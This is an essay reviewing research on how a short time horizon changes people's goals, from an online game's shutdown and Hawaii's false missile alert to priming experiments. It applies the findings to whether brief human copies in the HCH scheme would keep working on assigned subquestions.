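In most games of this kind, though, players gain levels quickly at first and slowly later, so a player's last day will usually look poor next to the average of all the earlier ones. Early leavers would have slowed down too, so analyzing them separately doesn't solve this. Comparing the last day with the week before would have been better. The rankings also show only how consistently each action fell, not how far. When the researchers added up everyone's actions week by week, they saw no extreme changes as the end approached.

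Natural slowing can't explain why players sent more mail and formed more parties. SST could explain it if players were turning toward people they were already close to, but Kang and colleagues interpret the temporary groups as new relationships. If players spent their last evening with strangers, that would count against SST. Players might have used the mail to say goodbye or to give away their belongings.

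Players didn't spend more of their in-game money near the end, perhaps because it takes time to enjoy a new house or boat. The researchers had expected them to spend more, since the money was about to become worthless.

To see whether players became sad, the researchers scored the words in public chat from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). Most daily scores were close to 5.4. They rose over the weeks in the expedition channel and didn't fall in the party or raid channels. On the last day, the typical player's chat became neither noticeably gloomier nor noticeably warmer, with a median shift of 0.01 points downward for stayers and 0.01 upward for early leavers.

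A few players became more violent. ArcheAge treats killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalizes the killer. Murders fell relative to permitted killings after the early weeks, then rose again in the last third of the trial, when the penalties would soon stop mattering. But only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks, and some of them had been doing so throughout the trial.

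Killing other players was among the ten actions that increased most consistently on the last day for players who quit early, but it ranked 48th for those who stayed until the end. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who stay feel some loyalty to the game, while people who quit have lost it. If they are right, a short future doesn't by itself make people stop caring how they treat others, and a copy who started out wanting to cooperate might keep wanting to.

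Kang and colleagues admit that it would be naive to equate the end of a game with the end of the world. Only the characters disappeared, and the players could expect to play again when the game was released. Some may also have played in the earlier trials and become used to losing everything.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to take shelter and said this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake, and the agency took 38 minutes to retract it. Psychologists could not ethically do this to people in an experiment, so the false alarm is a rare chance to learn how ordinary people behave when they believe they may have only minutes to live.

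Not everyone believed the alert for the full 38 minutes. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert* reports that Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard had tweeted by 8:19 that the alarm was false. Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher who began interviewing people in Hawaii two days later, met some people who had never thought the attack was real, according to UDaily's *False-alarm lessons*.

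The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* summarizes a survey, led by Sarah DeYoung, of how residents responded to the false missile alert. Most respondents didn't seek shelter immediately but looked for more information on news sites and social media and by watching what others did, which disaster researchers call "social milling". About 16% saw Gabbard's tweet and shared it. Harlow, in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*, reports that most respondents either searched social media or checked with family and friends to verify the alert.

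DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) recruited volunteers for *Death was not in the agenda for the day* through social media and email. These volunteers were probably more likely than others to look for news online during the alert. However, Trivedi's interviews suggest a similar reaction. People were most often confused, wondering where to shelter and whether to fetch their children from school, and almost nobody used the word "panic".

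The survey and the interviews suggest that panic was the exception. ScienceAlert gives a more dramatic account of "mass panic", in which parents pushed their children into storm drains and families called each other to say goodbye. Some people surely did these things.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, by Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analyzed 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes of Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. The tweets had four themes: trying to take in the alert, passing it on, checking whether it was real and expressing emotion. One person told friends "I love you all". Another woke up, started crying and called their parents.

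CDC's *MMWR News Synopsis* emphasizes that people who believed they were in danger went to Twitter for information. But Murthy and colleagues don't report how many tweets belonged to each theme, so we can't tell whether searching was more common than saying goodbye. Tweets are also a poor place to look for goodbyes, because somebody holding their children in a bathtub or calling their mother had no need to tweet one. The researchers found tweets by searching for words such as "ballistic" and "shelter", so they would have missed a message that said only "I love you, Mom".

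Fear complicates these results as well. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes an analysis of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after. The researchers found that the alarm made many people anxious and that the anxiety could persist after they knew they were safe. A terrified person may be unable to concentrate on an interest-rate problem, even if they would happily work on it with the same amount of time left but without the threat of a missile.

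### Information that can save you and progress that disappears

Many people in Hawaii looked for information when they thought they might have minutes to live, while ArcheAge players seem to have given up on progress with a day left in the game. The main difference is that the people in Hawaii could still use the information, while the players had little time left to use any progress they made.

Suppose a woman in Honolulu will live another 40 years if she survives the attack, and spending two minutes looking for a better shelter will raise her chance of surviving by one percentage point. Those two minutes gain her an expected 0.4 years, or nearly five months. Even if this is her last important decision, so much depends on it that information about shelters stays valuable until she can no longer act on it. By contrast, a level that a player gains ten minutes before a game shuts down is useful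 for ten minutes at most.

This makes the Hawaii alert weak evidence against SST. People who looked for news had an immediate, personal use for it and were not exploring for the sake of a distant future. The calls to relatives aren't strong evidence for the theory either, since a single call could serve to check the alert, make sure someone was safe and say goodbye. A proper test would need people who were certain that the missile was coming and that nothing could protect them. DeYoung and colleagues mention some fatalism among their respondents, and it would be useful to know how those people spent the time.

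For the copy himself, a subquestion about interest rates is much more like a quest than a search for shelter. His estimate won't give him any more time, and whatever he learns while producing it will disappear with him. If he cared only about his own future, he would have as little reason to work on the subquestion as a player has to gain a level just before the shutdown.

Unlike the player's level, though, the copy's answer survives. The nearest equivalent in ArcheAge would be a bug report. XLGames held the trial partly to find faults before release, so a player who reported a broken quest on the last day could still have helped the developers and later players. Kang and colleagues studied what players did inside the game, so nobody knows whether the people who stopped gaining levels also stopped reporting bugs.

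## Experiments that ask people to imagine little time left

Old people, cancer patients and Hong Kong residents before the handover differ from everyone else in many ways besides their time horizons. Researchers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which students imagine having six months to live and which imagine living to 120. The two groups should then be alike on average in health, upbringing and temperament, so any reliable difference in what they choose afterward must come from the instructions, which psychologists call a time-horizon prime.

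But instructions to imagine little time left may do more than shorten a person's time horizon. A student who imagines having six months to live may also feel sad, think about death or guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Random assignment can show that the instructions changed behavior, but not which of their effects was responsible.

### An imagined move and an imagined longer life

Fredrickson and Carstensen reported the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1990, alongside their card-sorting study. They had 380 people aged 11 to 92 choose among three social partners. When the researchers said nothing about time, older people preferred the familiar partner more than younger people did. When people imagined they were about to move across the country, younger people preferred the familiar partner as much as older people did.

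Moving across the country ends someone's time with the people around them but doesn't shorten their life. They may therefore have the same practical reasons to choose a relative as the families who were leaving Hong Kong.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz also did the opposite, asking people to imagine hearing from their doctor about a medical advance that would give them 20 more years in reasonably good health. Older people's preference for familiar partners was then no longer stronger than younger people's. This is better evidence, because nobody in the story moves away and the news is good, so neither separation nor fear can explain the result. Frailty and the era people grew up in can't easily explain it either, because imagining a medical advance changes neither. However, a new friend is worth more to somebody with 20 extra years, so the result doesn't tell us whether people wanted different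 things or only calculated differently.

Segerstrom and colleagues ran two experiments on mental tiredness, the first with 101 younger adults and the second with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Participants who were not tired preferred close partners over knowledgeable ones more strongly when time seemed limited. Among tired participants, how much time seemed left made no difference. In the second experiment, tired younger adults preferred close partners whichever future they had imagined, while tired older adults had a weaker preference for one kind of partner over the other.

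These results need confirming, though. The second experiment divided only 81 people among the combinations of age, tiredness and time horizon, and many laboratories have failed to reproduce other effects of this type of fatigue.

### Bucket lists and the value of calm

When people choose among three partners, the researchers decide what each option represents. In *Before I Die* (2018), Chu, Grühn and Holland instead let people describe their own goals. They asked people to imagine an open-ended future, six months to live or, in the second of two experiments, one week to live, and to write a bucket list, a list of things to do before dying. The motives behind the goals depended on both the time horizon and the writer's age, so a short horizon didn't simply make young people's lists like old people's.

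Someone with a week left can't learn Portuguese or raise a child, so those goals will disappear from a bucket list even if the person still wants them. The words "before I die" also make everyone think about death, including the people with an open-ended future. And a bucket list is a poor measure of interest in routine work, since hardly anyone lists it however much time they have.

In *Limited Time Perspective Increases the Value of Calm*, Jiang, Fung and colleagues asked 258 Hong Kong Chinese adults aged 18 to 80 to imagine either moving to a developing country in two weeks, without family or friends, or living 20 years longer than expected. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. Those who imagined the move rated calm, peaceful and relaxed feelings 3.91 on average, against 3.77 for those who imagined a longer life. For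 excited and enthusiastic feelings, the averages were 3.25 and 3.33. Those who imagined the move also chose the calmer of two health care options, such as a soothing drug over a stimulating one, more often (59% of the time, against 51%).

These differences are small, and the difference in how much people valued calm depends on the analysis. The researchers adjusted for how calm and excited people said they actually felt. But people reported those feelings after the prime, and the two groups' answers differed, so the adjustment may have undone some of the benefit of random assignment. Without the adjustment, the difference in how much people valued calm is about 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The difference in health care choices would still be significant, but only barely.

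A lonely move to an unfamiliar country is also stressful, which gives people a reason to want calm regardless of how much time they have left. The imagined scenarios also hardly affected how long the future seemed. On a seven-point scale, people who imagined the move rated their future 4.01, and people who imagined 20 extra years rated it 4.29.

### Endings at work

The prime that Shavit and colleagues gave American workers had a much stronger effect on perceived time. In the separate group of 99 people, the average rating of time left in the job was 2.3 when the instructions described a contract about to expire, 3.7 when they didn't mention time, and 4.9 when they described a company that wanted the worker to stay considerably longer than planned.

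Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the workers whose contract was expiring chose to help a colleague less often than those who were told nothing about time. The table shows all three options, with percentages estimated from the researchers' statistical model for a worker of average age (about 45).

| What workers imagined | Help a colleague | Advance own career | Take the company in a new direction |
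|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about time | 47% | 30% | 22% |
| Contract about to expire | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| Staying longer than planned | 31% | 41% | 28% |

The last column is closest to a copy's situation, because a worker who leaves in a few months won't be there when the company benefits from its new direction. As SST predicts, workers who were leaving chose this project least often and those who were staying chose it most often, but the drop from 22% to 18% could easily be chance. Nearly a fifth of the departing workers still chose a project that would mostly benefit other people.

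Other researchers have found that an ending at work makes people prefer familiar company. Shavit and colleagues describe two studies in which Hommelhoff, Müller and Scheibe found that employees who imagined a long future in their job wanted to spend lunch breaks with colleagues who might be useful to them later, while those who imagined a short one preferred colleagues they were close to. In *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams*, Gärtner and Hertel (2017) found that limiting people's imagined time at work made them more likely, whatever their age, to stay with a familiar team than to join a new one that offered chances to learn. So people who are about to leave a job seem to want the company of colleagues they like, but not to do more of those colleagues' work.

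### Memory and attention

Researchers have also used primes to test SST's explanation of the positivity effect, which is older people's relative preference for positive material. If expecting little time ahead causes this preference, young people who imagine having little time left should show it too.

Barber, Opitz and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking about a limited future enhances the positivity*, tested this with memory for pictures. They asked 77 younger adults (about 20 years old on average) and 76 older ones (about 69) to imagine a future in good health. Half imagined having six months to live, and half imagined living to 120. Both groups had at least five minutes to write about how this would change their spending, activities and goals. The participants then saw 70 pictures (28 positive, 28 negative and 14 neutral) for two seconds each and described as many as they could remember.

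The researchers scored each person by subtracting the number of negative pictures remembered from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total remembered, including neutral pictures. People who had imagined having six months left scored higher than people who had imagined living to 120, and this was equally true of both age groups. Younger people in the six-month group remembered about one fewer negative picture (8.1 against 9.2), while older people remembered about one more positive picture (9.8 against 8.8).

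This experiment had no neutral condition, so imagining a long future might have made people's memories more negative. Barber and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online, using 14 pictures and adding a neutral group who wrote about what they had done that day. The final sample was 111 people, mostly in their twenties and thirties. Those who imagined having six months left again scored highest. They remembered as many positive pictures as the neutral group (about 2.6) but fewer negative ones (2.0 against 2.5).

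Imagining six months to live also put people in a worse mood. They averaged 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 76 in the neutral group. Low mood can't easily explain why the six-month group remembered fewer negative pictures, because people in a bad mood usually remember more negative things, as they did in this sample. If anything, it may have hidden part of the effect. But the groups differed by an average of half a picture in a sample of 111, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

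*Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024) describes a similar experiment on attention, with 31 older adults (aged 75 to 93) and 92 younger adults (aged 18 to 23). The researchers led 40 of the younger adults to feel that they had less time left to live. Everyone then did a dot-probe task, in which two pictures appear side by side and a mark replaces one of them. People respond faster to the mark if it appears where they were already looking, so reaction times show which picture drew their attention. The older adults and the younger adults who were led to feel they had less time paid more attention to positive pictures than to negative ones, but the other 52 younger adults didn't.

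But the positive pictures didn't make anyone feel better. People's attention wasn't related to their emotions during the task, although SST explains the positivity effect as a way of feeling good while time is short. Kennedy and Mather also note, from the same results, that the two groups of younger adults differed only modestly and showed a similar pattern.

Earlier attempts had given mixed results. Barber and colleagues describe an experiment by Kellough and Knight in which younger adults imagined that it was their graduation day and older adults imagined having 20 more years to live. The older adults judged ambiguous faces less positively than a comparison group did, as SST predicts, but the younger adults' judgments didn't change. Demeyer and De Raedt asked people to think about events in the next two days or the next ten years, and found no effect on attention. Barber and colleagues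 doubt that either task properly shortened people's sense of the time they had left. Graduation is also a beginning, and people can think about the next two days without imagining that they will die soon after.

### Three experiments that found no shift

*About time?* (Kennedy and Mather, 2026) is the most thorough challenge. Its experiments used the same writing prompts as the 2016 memory experiments, which Mara Mather had also worked on, about having six more months to live or living to 120. All the participants were students of about 20.

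In the first experiment, 236 students watched streams of 17 pictures, each visible for a tenth of a second. One was a landscape turned on its side, and the students had to report whether it was turned left or right. In most streams, a picture of people or animals appeared shortly before the landscape. People often miss the landscape when this earlier picture is emotionally powerful, because it captures their attention. Older people miss it more often than younger people after a positive picture, and less often after a negative one. Kennedy and Mather therefore expected students who had imagined having six months to live to do worse after positive pictures, relative to negative ones, than the other students.

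Emotional pictures distracted everybody, and the time horizon had no significant effect. When the researchers looked only at the conditions most likely to show a difference, the difference came close to significance (*p* = 0.053). They then repeated the experiment with 431 students, having registered their plan in advance, and found no sign of an effect. The results were about eight times more likely if the prime didn't influence attention in this way than if it did.

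A time horizon could still affect memory without affecting such rapid attention. In the third experiment, 259 students did both the picture-stream task and a memory task modeled on the one from 2016. Each student did both tasks twice, once after imagining they had six months to live and once after imagining they would live to 120, in random order. The experiment again found no effect on attention, and it found none on memory in the group as a whole.

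Memory did depend on which future the students imagined first, though. Those who imagined the long life first showed no effect. Those who imagined six months first then remembered fewer positive pictures than negative ones, which is the opposite of what SST predicts. After imagining the long life, they remembered the two kinds about equally. Kennedy and Mather hadn't planned to divide the students this way, and they say the reason for the reversal isn't clear. This one comparison isn't enough to conclude that a short horizon makes people dwell on bad things. But the third experiment, which had more than twice as many participants as the second experiment of 2016, didn't reproduce the earlier result.

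One explanation is that the prime didn't change how much time people felt they had. In the first two experiments, the students rated three statements, such as "My future seems infinite to me", from 1 to 7. The table shows their average ratings and how much their mood, measured from 0 to 100, changed during the writing task.

| Experiment and imagined future | Future rating | Change in mood |
|---|---|---|
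| First: six months | 4.82 | −3.4 |
| First: life to 120 | 4.78 | +4.2 |
| First: nothing about the future | 5.08 | +1.1 |
| Second: six months | 4.88 | −2.5 |
| Second: life to 120 | 5.01 | +4.1 |
| Second: nothing about the future | 4.89 | +1.5 |

None of the differences in future ratings were significant, but students who imagined having six months to live ended up in a worse mood than those who imagined a long life. The prime evidently made them gloomier without making their real future seem shorter. This is hardly surprising, since a healthy student can write thoughtfully about having six months to live and still know that most of her life is ahead of her.

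The students rated their futures only after about 15 minutes of picture streams, so an earlier effect may have worn off. Barber and colleagues also gave the writing task to 251 other people and asked them immediately afterward how far through life they felt they were. Those who had imagined having six months left felt slightly further along, but the difference was borderline significant. Defenders of SST could also repeat the objection in *What's time got to do with it?* that such questions don't measure how much people value their time. After writing about death, a student might value her time more without thinking she has less of it.

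If the prime failed to shorten the students' time horizons, the three experiments aren't evidence against SST, but the 2016 memory results, which used the same prime, aren't good evidence for it either. Kennedy and Mather cite Barber and Kim's suggestion that the writing task makes people think about meaningful things, and that this may produce the positivity effect whether or not their time horizon changes. Some students who imagined living to 120 wrote that they would spend the extra years with their loved ones, an answer SST would predict from the students who imagined having little time left.

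These experiments also don't test whether people with little time left choose different goals. Kennedy and Mather didn't ask the students whether they would rather see a relative or meet an author, so their findings don't change the earlier results on social partners. SST could be right about goals and wrong about the positivity effect, which may have another cause. Mather has proposed that it could be a side effect of processes that calm an overactive arousal system in the aging brain. A copy of a young man wouldn't have an aging brain, but he would have goals, so the results on social partners and projects are more relevant to him.

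### Guessing the expected answer

Participants in an experiment often try to work out its purpose and may behave accordingly, either to be helpful or because they assume there is a right answer. This is an obvious danger when they are asked to imagine that they are about to move away, and then to choose between a close relative and a stranger who wrote a book. Almost everyone knows from films and novels what people are supposed to do when time is running out, so a participant could choose the relative because it seems the appropriate answer, whatever she would do in real life.

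Some of the instructions make it easier for participants to guess what the researchers expect. Barber and colleagues had people in the six-month condition reflect on the need to focus more on the present, which is close to the change in goals that SST predicts. The participants would have had more trouble guessing that they should remember fewer unpleasant pictures, especially in the second experiment, where the memory test was a surprise. Results on memory or rapid attention are therefore more convincing than results on stated choices, but they are also less consistent. This could be because guessing produced some of the effects on stated choices, or because a few minutes of imagination can change what people say they want but not where their attention goes in a fifth of a second.

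In their third experiment, Kennedy and Mather told students that the questions would make them think about time in different ways, and asked them to keep thinking about this during the tasks. In 2016 the researchers had presented the writing and the pictures as separate tasks. Kennedy and Mather suggest that students who consciously connected the two may have assumed that thinking about dying should make a person gloomy, and remembered the pictures accordingly. If so, the effect of a prime depends on what people expect it to do.

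The contract experiment is evidence that participants don't always give the answer researchers want, but the workers may still have given the answer that seemed sensible for someone about to start a new job.

Vahle and Tomasik tried a less obvious prime, which Shavit and colleagues also describe. They had young adults take on the body of an older avatar, without telling them to imagine a short future, and the young adults' social preferences moved toward those of older people. But people who see themselves in an old body may start to act as they think old people act, and most people think of the old as fond of their families. Researchers could check how serious this problem is by describing an experiment to a separate group and asking them to predict its results. If that group predicts the shift in social partners accurately, the original participants could have done so too.

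### Reminders of death

Many primes also remind people that they will die. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in the 1980s, this reminder could be what changes their goals. They argue that people control their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation or a body of knowledge, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. Reminders of death should therefore make people defend these beliefs more strongly. In later versions of the theory, people also turn to those they love.

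In a typical experiment, some participants write briefly about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them physically when they die. Others write about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone judges something that bears on their beliefs. For example, American students might read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticizes it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favor the pro-American writer more strongly than the others do.

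Both theories predict that a man with six months to live will want to be with his wife. Their predictions differ when something other than life is ending. People who imagine moving across the country, or who are choosing lunch companions near the end of a job, have little reason to think about death, but they still prefer people they are close to. Reminders of death therefore can't be the whole explanation. They are a more plausible explanation of results from studies that ask people to imagine having six months to live, since it is hard to do that without thinking about dying.

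Barber and colleagues mention an experiment by DeWall and Baumeister in which positive emotional information came to mind more readily for students who had reflected on their own death than for comparison groups. This looks like a positivity effect, but the researchers didn't tell the students how soon they would die. Thinking about death might have made their time feel short, or it might have prompted them to comfort themselves. In another experiment that Barber and colleagues describe, students enjoyed a chocolate more when they knew it was the last one they would taste. This experiment involved an ending without mentioning death, but a last chocolate may have little to do with how much time people think they have.

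Mentioning death can make the future seem shorter. Kerry and Embretson (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Competing Age-Predictions of Future Time Perspective*, asked 207 full-time workers aged 45 to 60 how long they expected to live. They randomly assigned some to estimate the age they would live to and others the age they would die by. Those asked about dying then saw their future as more limited. Both groups were estimating the same thing, so researchers can't assume that a prime about death affects only fear, or that a prime about time affects only time horizons. One way to separate the two effects is to have everybody imagine the same number of years left, then ask half to focus on what they would do in those years and half on dying at the end.

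The findings of terror management theory have been very hard to replicate. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) reviewed 277 experiments and reported a fairly large average effect, with a correlation of 0.35. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues had 17 laboratories repeat a classic version of the essay experiment with 1,550 participants, and found no effect even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that many laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and argued that the effect appears if we keep only the samples that were large enough. Even so, an effect as strong as the 2010 review reported should have been easy to find.

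This failure makes terror management theory a weaker rival to SST, but it should also worry researchers who use the six-month prime. They also ask people to write about the end of their lives for a few minutes and then measure something else. If the best-known version of that procedure has little effect in large samples, we should expect some of the smaller experiments on time horizons to fail in large samples too.

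### Stated preferences and effort

In most of these experiments, people only say what they would choose. People who picked the relative didn't have to give up half an hour with an interesting author, and the workers didn't have to start the project they selected. People who imagine dying expect to feel gloomier than dying people seem to feel (Goranson et al.), and they may be just as wrong about whether they would still want to learn anything.

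A copy has only one question to work on, so his goals would matter mainly by affecting how hard he works on it. A better test would ask people to imagine having little time left, then give them a dull, abstract task and measure how well they did it. Researchers on the positivity effect have done something close to this without intending to, since they gave participants tasks that the participants hadn't chosen and had no personal reason to care about.

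Kennedy and Mather found no significant difference in overall accuracy between students who imagined a short future, a long one or nothing about time. The students had to report which way a landscape was turned, 192 times in about 15 minutes, which is as dry as most subquestions. If imagining six months to live had made them lose interest in such work, they should have made more mistakes overall, whatever kind of picture came before the landscape. The second experiment had about 145 students in each group, so a drop of a third of a standard deviation would probably have shown up. Barber and colleagues likewise found that people who imagined having six months to live remembered about as many pictures in total as everyone else. In their first experiment, younger adults remembered 18.7 pictures after imagining six months and 19.7 after imagining a life to 120, while older adults remembered 20.7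 and 19.3, respectively.

Kennedy and Mather excluded students whose accuracy was below 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so this would have removed anyone who gave up completely. The exclusions probably don't explain the result, because they removed only 15 of the 446 students who finished the second experiment, and the six-month group was still the largest of the three afterward.

These results are mildly reassuring about a copy's effort, but they have the same weakness as the results on attention. If the prime didn't make the students' own futures seem shorter, we wouldn't expect it to affect their effort either. The students also still had reasons to do the task properly, such as wanting the course credit. Telling left from right in a stream of pictures requires alertness but very little thought. Somebody could do it while thinking about their family, but it would be much harder to estimate interest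 rates while doing so.

*Thinking Into the Future* (2019) treats self-control as giving priority to distant motives over immediate ones when the two conflict. It describes three studies of how people's attention to the past, present or future affects the strength of those motives. On this view, thinking about the future makes it easier to keep doing something tedious for a later benefit. The studies weren't about having little time left, and someone with little time left can still think about the future, as a woman does when she plans her grandchildren's education without expecting to live to see it.

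People also imagined having much more time than a copy would have. They pictured a week, two weeks or several months before the ending, which is long enough to visit relatives, settle a quarrel or finish a project. Someone with fifteen minutes left couldn't achieve most of the emotionally meaningful goals that people name in these experiments, and it isn't obvious whether they would long for those goals more or stop thinking about them.

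## Does the finding carry over to a copy?

The people in all these studies had bodies, families and some life outside the experiment. With no copies to study, we can only argue from what these people did, and the argument that a copy in HCH would lose interest in his subquestion needs four premises:

1. He sees his own future as short.
2. Seeing it that way changes his goals within minutes or hours.
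3. The subquestion isn't emotionally meaningful to him.
4. The change is strong enough to reduce his work on an assigned question, even though he can't reach anyone he loves.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, but the copy might still stop working for other reasons, such as fear, loneliness, or anger at whoever made him. SST is about the effect of time left, which we can isolate by comparing two copies in identical rooms with the same subquestion. Both know they are copies, but one will end after fifteen minutes, while the other will finish the work and then live for fifty years.

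### Dying, or forgetting a day

A copy sees his future as short only if he knows that he is a copy. The definition of HCH, read strictly, seems to rule out his knowing this, since a copy who reacted to being a copy might not answer exactly as Hugh would. So each copy would have to believe whatever the original Hugh believes when he sits down to work.

But Hugh may know how the machine works. If every copy in the tree that cousin_it described used all its queries, about 1.1 billion people would be facing a question, and at most one would be the original. Unless something in the room showed otherwise, a Hugh who knew this should conclude that he was almost certainly a copy. The original would reason the same way, so he might feel short of time even though he had decades left.

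*Digital People FAQ*, by Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses computer simulations of specific people. It describes one fairly optimistic future in which the law requires that such people know their situation and guarantees each of them a long life if they want one. A copy there would know he was a copy without being short of time, but a copy in HCH who knew this would have no guarantee of a long life.

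Even then, whether the copy's future is short depends on whom he counts as himself. In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, you are a digital person with a deadline at work, so you arrange for a temporary copy of yourself to help, only half listening to the company's explanation. You go to sleep and wake up alone in a pleasant hotel room. You reach for your phone out of habit and join a video call, and the person on the other end is you. Your other self wants you to write the first half of the report.

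You protest that you wanted to make a copy, not be one. The original offers you dinner with your favorite people at your favorite restaurant once the work is done. You will then go to sleep, and tomorrow somebody will wake up with your mind, friends and memories, except for the memory of today. The original compares this to an ordinary night's sleep, but you still think it "might be dying". If you refuse to work, you lose the dinner, spend the day in the hotel and the few blocks around it, and still end that night.

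Karnofsky imagines that some people would go ahead at this point. For those who wouldn't, the original has two more offers, which work by giving the copy a future. The copy can do the work and then retire to a community of digital people who run very slowly, which would feel normal to them. Or it can carry on at full speed as the original's twin, if both agree never to make a temporary copy again.

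The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects much less hesitation. He describes an economy run by "ems", which are emulations of human brains. At the start of a workday, ems make copies of themselves, called spurs, that retire or end by the close of that day. Spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take what feels to the spur like an hour. In Hanson's account, ems think of a spur's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

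Others describe the same event differently. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, says that a spur will "end" and immediately adds that this means dying. *What about transhumans and beyond* expresses wariness even about moving a mind onto a computer, because it looks like copying a person and deleting the original, and cites a simple wish not to die.

Two copies could agree about every fact and still have very different time horizons. If each rated the statement "Many opportunities await me in the future" from 1 to 7, a copy who thinks he is dying would answer 1, while a copy who thinks he is about to forget a day would give the same answer Hugh gave yesterday, perhaps 6. SST predicts that only the first copy's goals will change.

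Hanson notes that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks, so the copy who expects to forget has no reason to study anything for his own later use. But he has good reason to finish the report, since he believes he will still have the job tomorrow.

The nearest human case is probably sedation. Patients who take a drug such as midazolam before a medical procedure can often talk and follow instructions, then remember little or nothing of it. They usually know this beforehand and don't regard it as dying. But the patient has the same body throughout, whereas a copy has to identify with somebody who was elsewhere the whole time.

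A copy would also find it harder to identify with an original who had died. Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain. If the scan killed Hugh, no one would be carrying on his life with only a day missing, though the designers could start another copy from the same scan.

Hanson's prediction is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would feel, because in his economy most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people, and competition would presumably favor those who didn't mind ending. Agreeing in advance isn't strong evidence either. Karnofsky's copy remembers signing up, but when he did, he pictured himself as the one who would stay.

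SST and Hanson's account make different predictions that could be tested if ems existed. Hanson expects ems to prefer peace to excitement and have stronger attachments as they get older. If SST is right that these changes in humans come from having less time left, a 50-year-old em with centuries of work ahead should resemble a young person, and a newly made spur who believes he is about to die should have the strongest attachments.

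### How fast goals could change

A copy who believes he has fifteen minutes left can see immediately that he will have no use for what he learns. But what he wants might take longer to change, and we don't know from the human studies how long that takes in someone who sincerely believes he has minutes left. People in the experiments made different choices within minutes of imagining a short future, while the goals of women with breast cancer seem to have changed over years after diagnosis, if they changed at all.

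The speed of the change matters because the copies live so briefly. If it takes an hour, copies that live fifteen minutes or an hour will finish their work with Hugh's ordinary goals, while a copy that lives eight hours will have altered goals for seven hours, or 88% of his life. If it takes one minute, even the fifteen-minute copy will have altered goals for 93% of his life.

Habit would also keep the shortest-lived copies from changing their goals. A copy picks up where Hugh left off, so if Hugh sat down meaning to work, the copy will start by working. Karnofsky's copy joins the call before he has thought about what he is. Someone absorbed in a crossword can go fifteen minutes without thinking about anything else, and a copy absorbed in a proof might too.

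On the other hand, a copy would get more definite news about its ending than anyone in these studies did. The cancer patients didn't have a date, and the students who imagined dying knew they were pretending. If people change faster when the ending is closer and more certain, a copy could change faster than any of them. But the best evidence for rapid change comes from what people say they would choose, and to predict how a copy would change we need evidence about what people come to want.

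### An hour to check a lemma

Suppose Hugh is a mathematician, and one of his copies has an hour to check the proof of a lemma, a small result that a larger proof relies on. Nobody tells the copy what the larger proof is for. According to the lemma, if a network of *n* points has more than (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 links, with at most one link between any two points, you can get from any point to any other. With ten points, that means more than 36 of the 45 possible links.

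The proof he receives calculates the most links a network can have when it is split into two separate groups. It assumes that the maximum occurs when the groups are equal in size. With ten points, two groups of five can have 10 links each, or 20 altogether, but one point on its own and a group of nine can have 36, so the assumption is wrong. The lemma is true but the proof is faulty, and anyone who reuses the faulty step might conclude that 21 links are always enough. To catch the mistake, the copy has to try some numbers rather than just read the sentence and decide it sounds reasonable.

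This task has few of the features that researchers have counted as emotionally meaningful. It doesn't mention any people, the copy doesn't know who wants the answer, and what he learns about networks will disappear with him. But he will find out within the hour whether the proof works, so he can satisfy any curiosity he has about it. That makes checking a lemma better suited to a short life than learning a new field. And if Hugh enjoys finding mistakes in proofs, the copy may have a good hour without knowing what the proof is for.

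Now suppose he knows the purpose. Ten hospitals are connected by 45 emergency lines, one between each pair. If any eight lines fail, 37 remain, so the lemma guarantees that every hospital can still reach all the others, directly or by relay. The mathematics is the same, but the copy now knows that his hour of work might protect patients. In the lunch formula, *M* changes from one unknown questioner to everyone those hospitals serve. That makes the work a form of generativity, which some researchers include among emotionally meaningful goals.

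A copy could learn the purpose of his task through a measure suggested for another reason. In the comments on Christiano's post, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send the whole chain of earlier questions with each new one, to catch problems that go in circles. The copy checking the lemma could then read back through the chain to the part about the hospitals.

However, knowing more about the tree might discourage him. Vaniver also pointed out that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. A copy who realized this could decide that his own check hardly mattered. That would be a mistake, because his branch may depend on his answer, and if he talks himself out of checking the lemma, the other copies who received it probably will too.

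Whether Hugh volunteered may also matter. Hanson suggests that ems who can veto copies feel stronger ownership of their existence. A copy of a volunteer remembers making the decision, so giving up on the lemma would mean abandoning a plan that still feels like his own. But *Digital People FAQ* describes a future in which copies have their own rights and owe nothing to their creators. A copy who saw things that way might think Hugh had made the decision for someone else.

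Finally, Hugh might already care about the project. If he has spent ten years trying to make hospital networks safer, his copy needs no persuading. The table combines the three conditions in a few ways. Its last column is guesswork, because the experiments on time horizons didn't vary these conditions.

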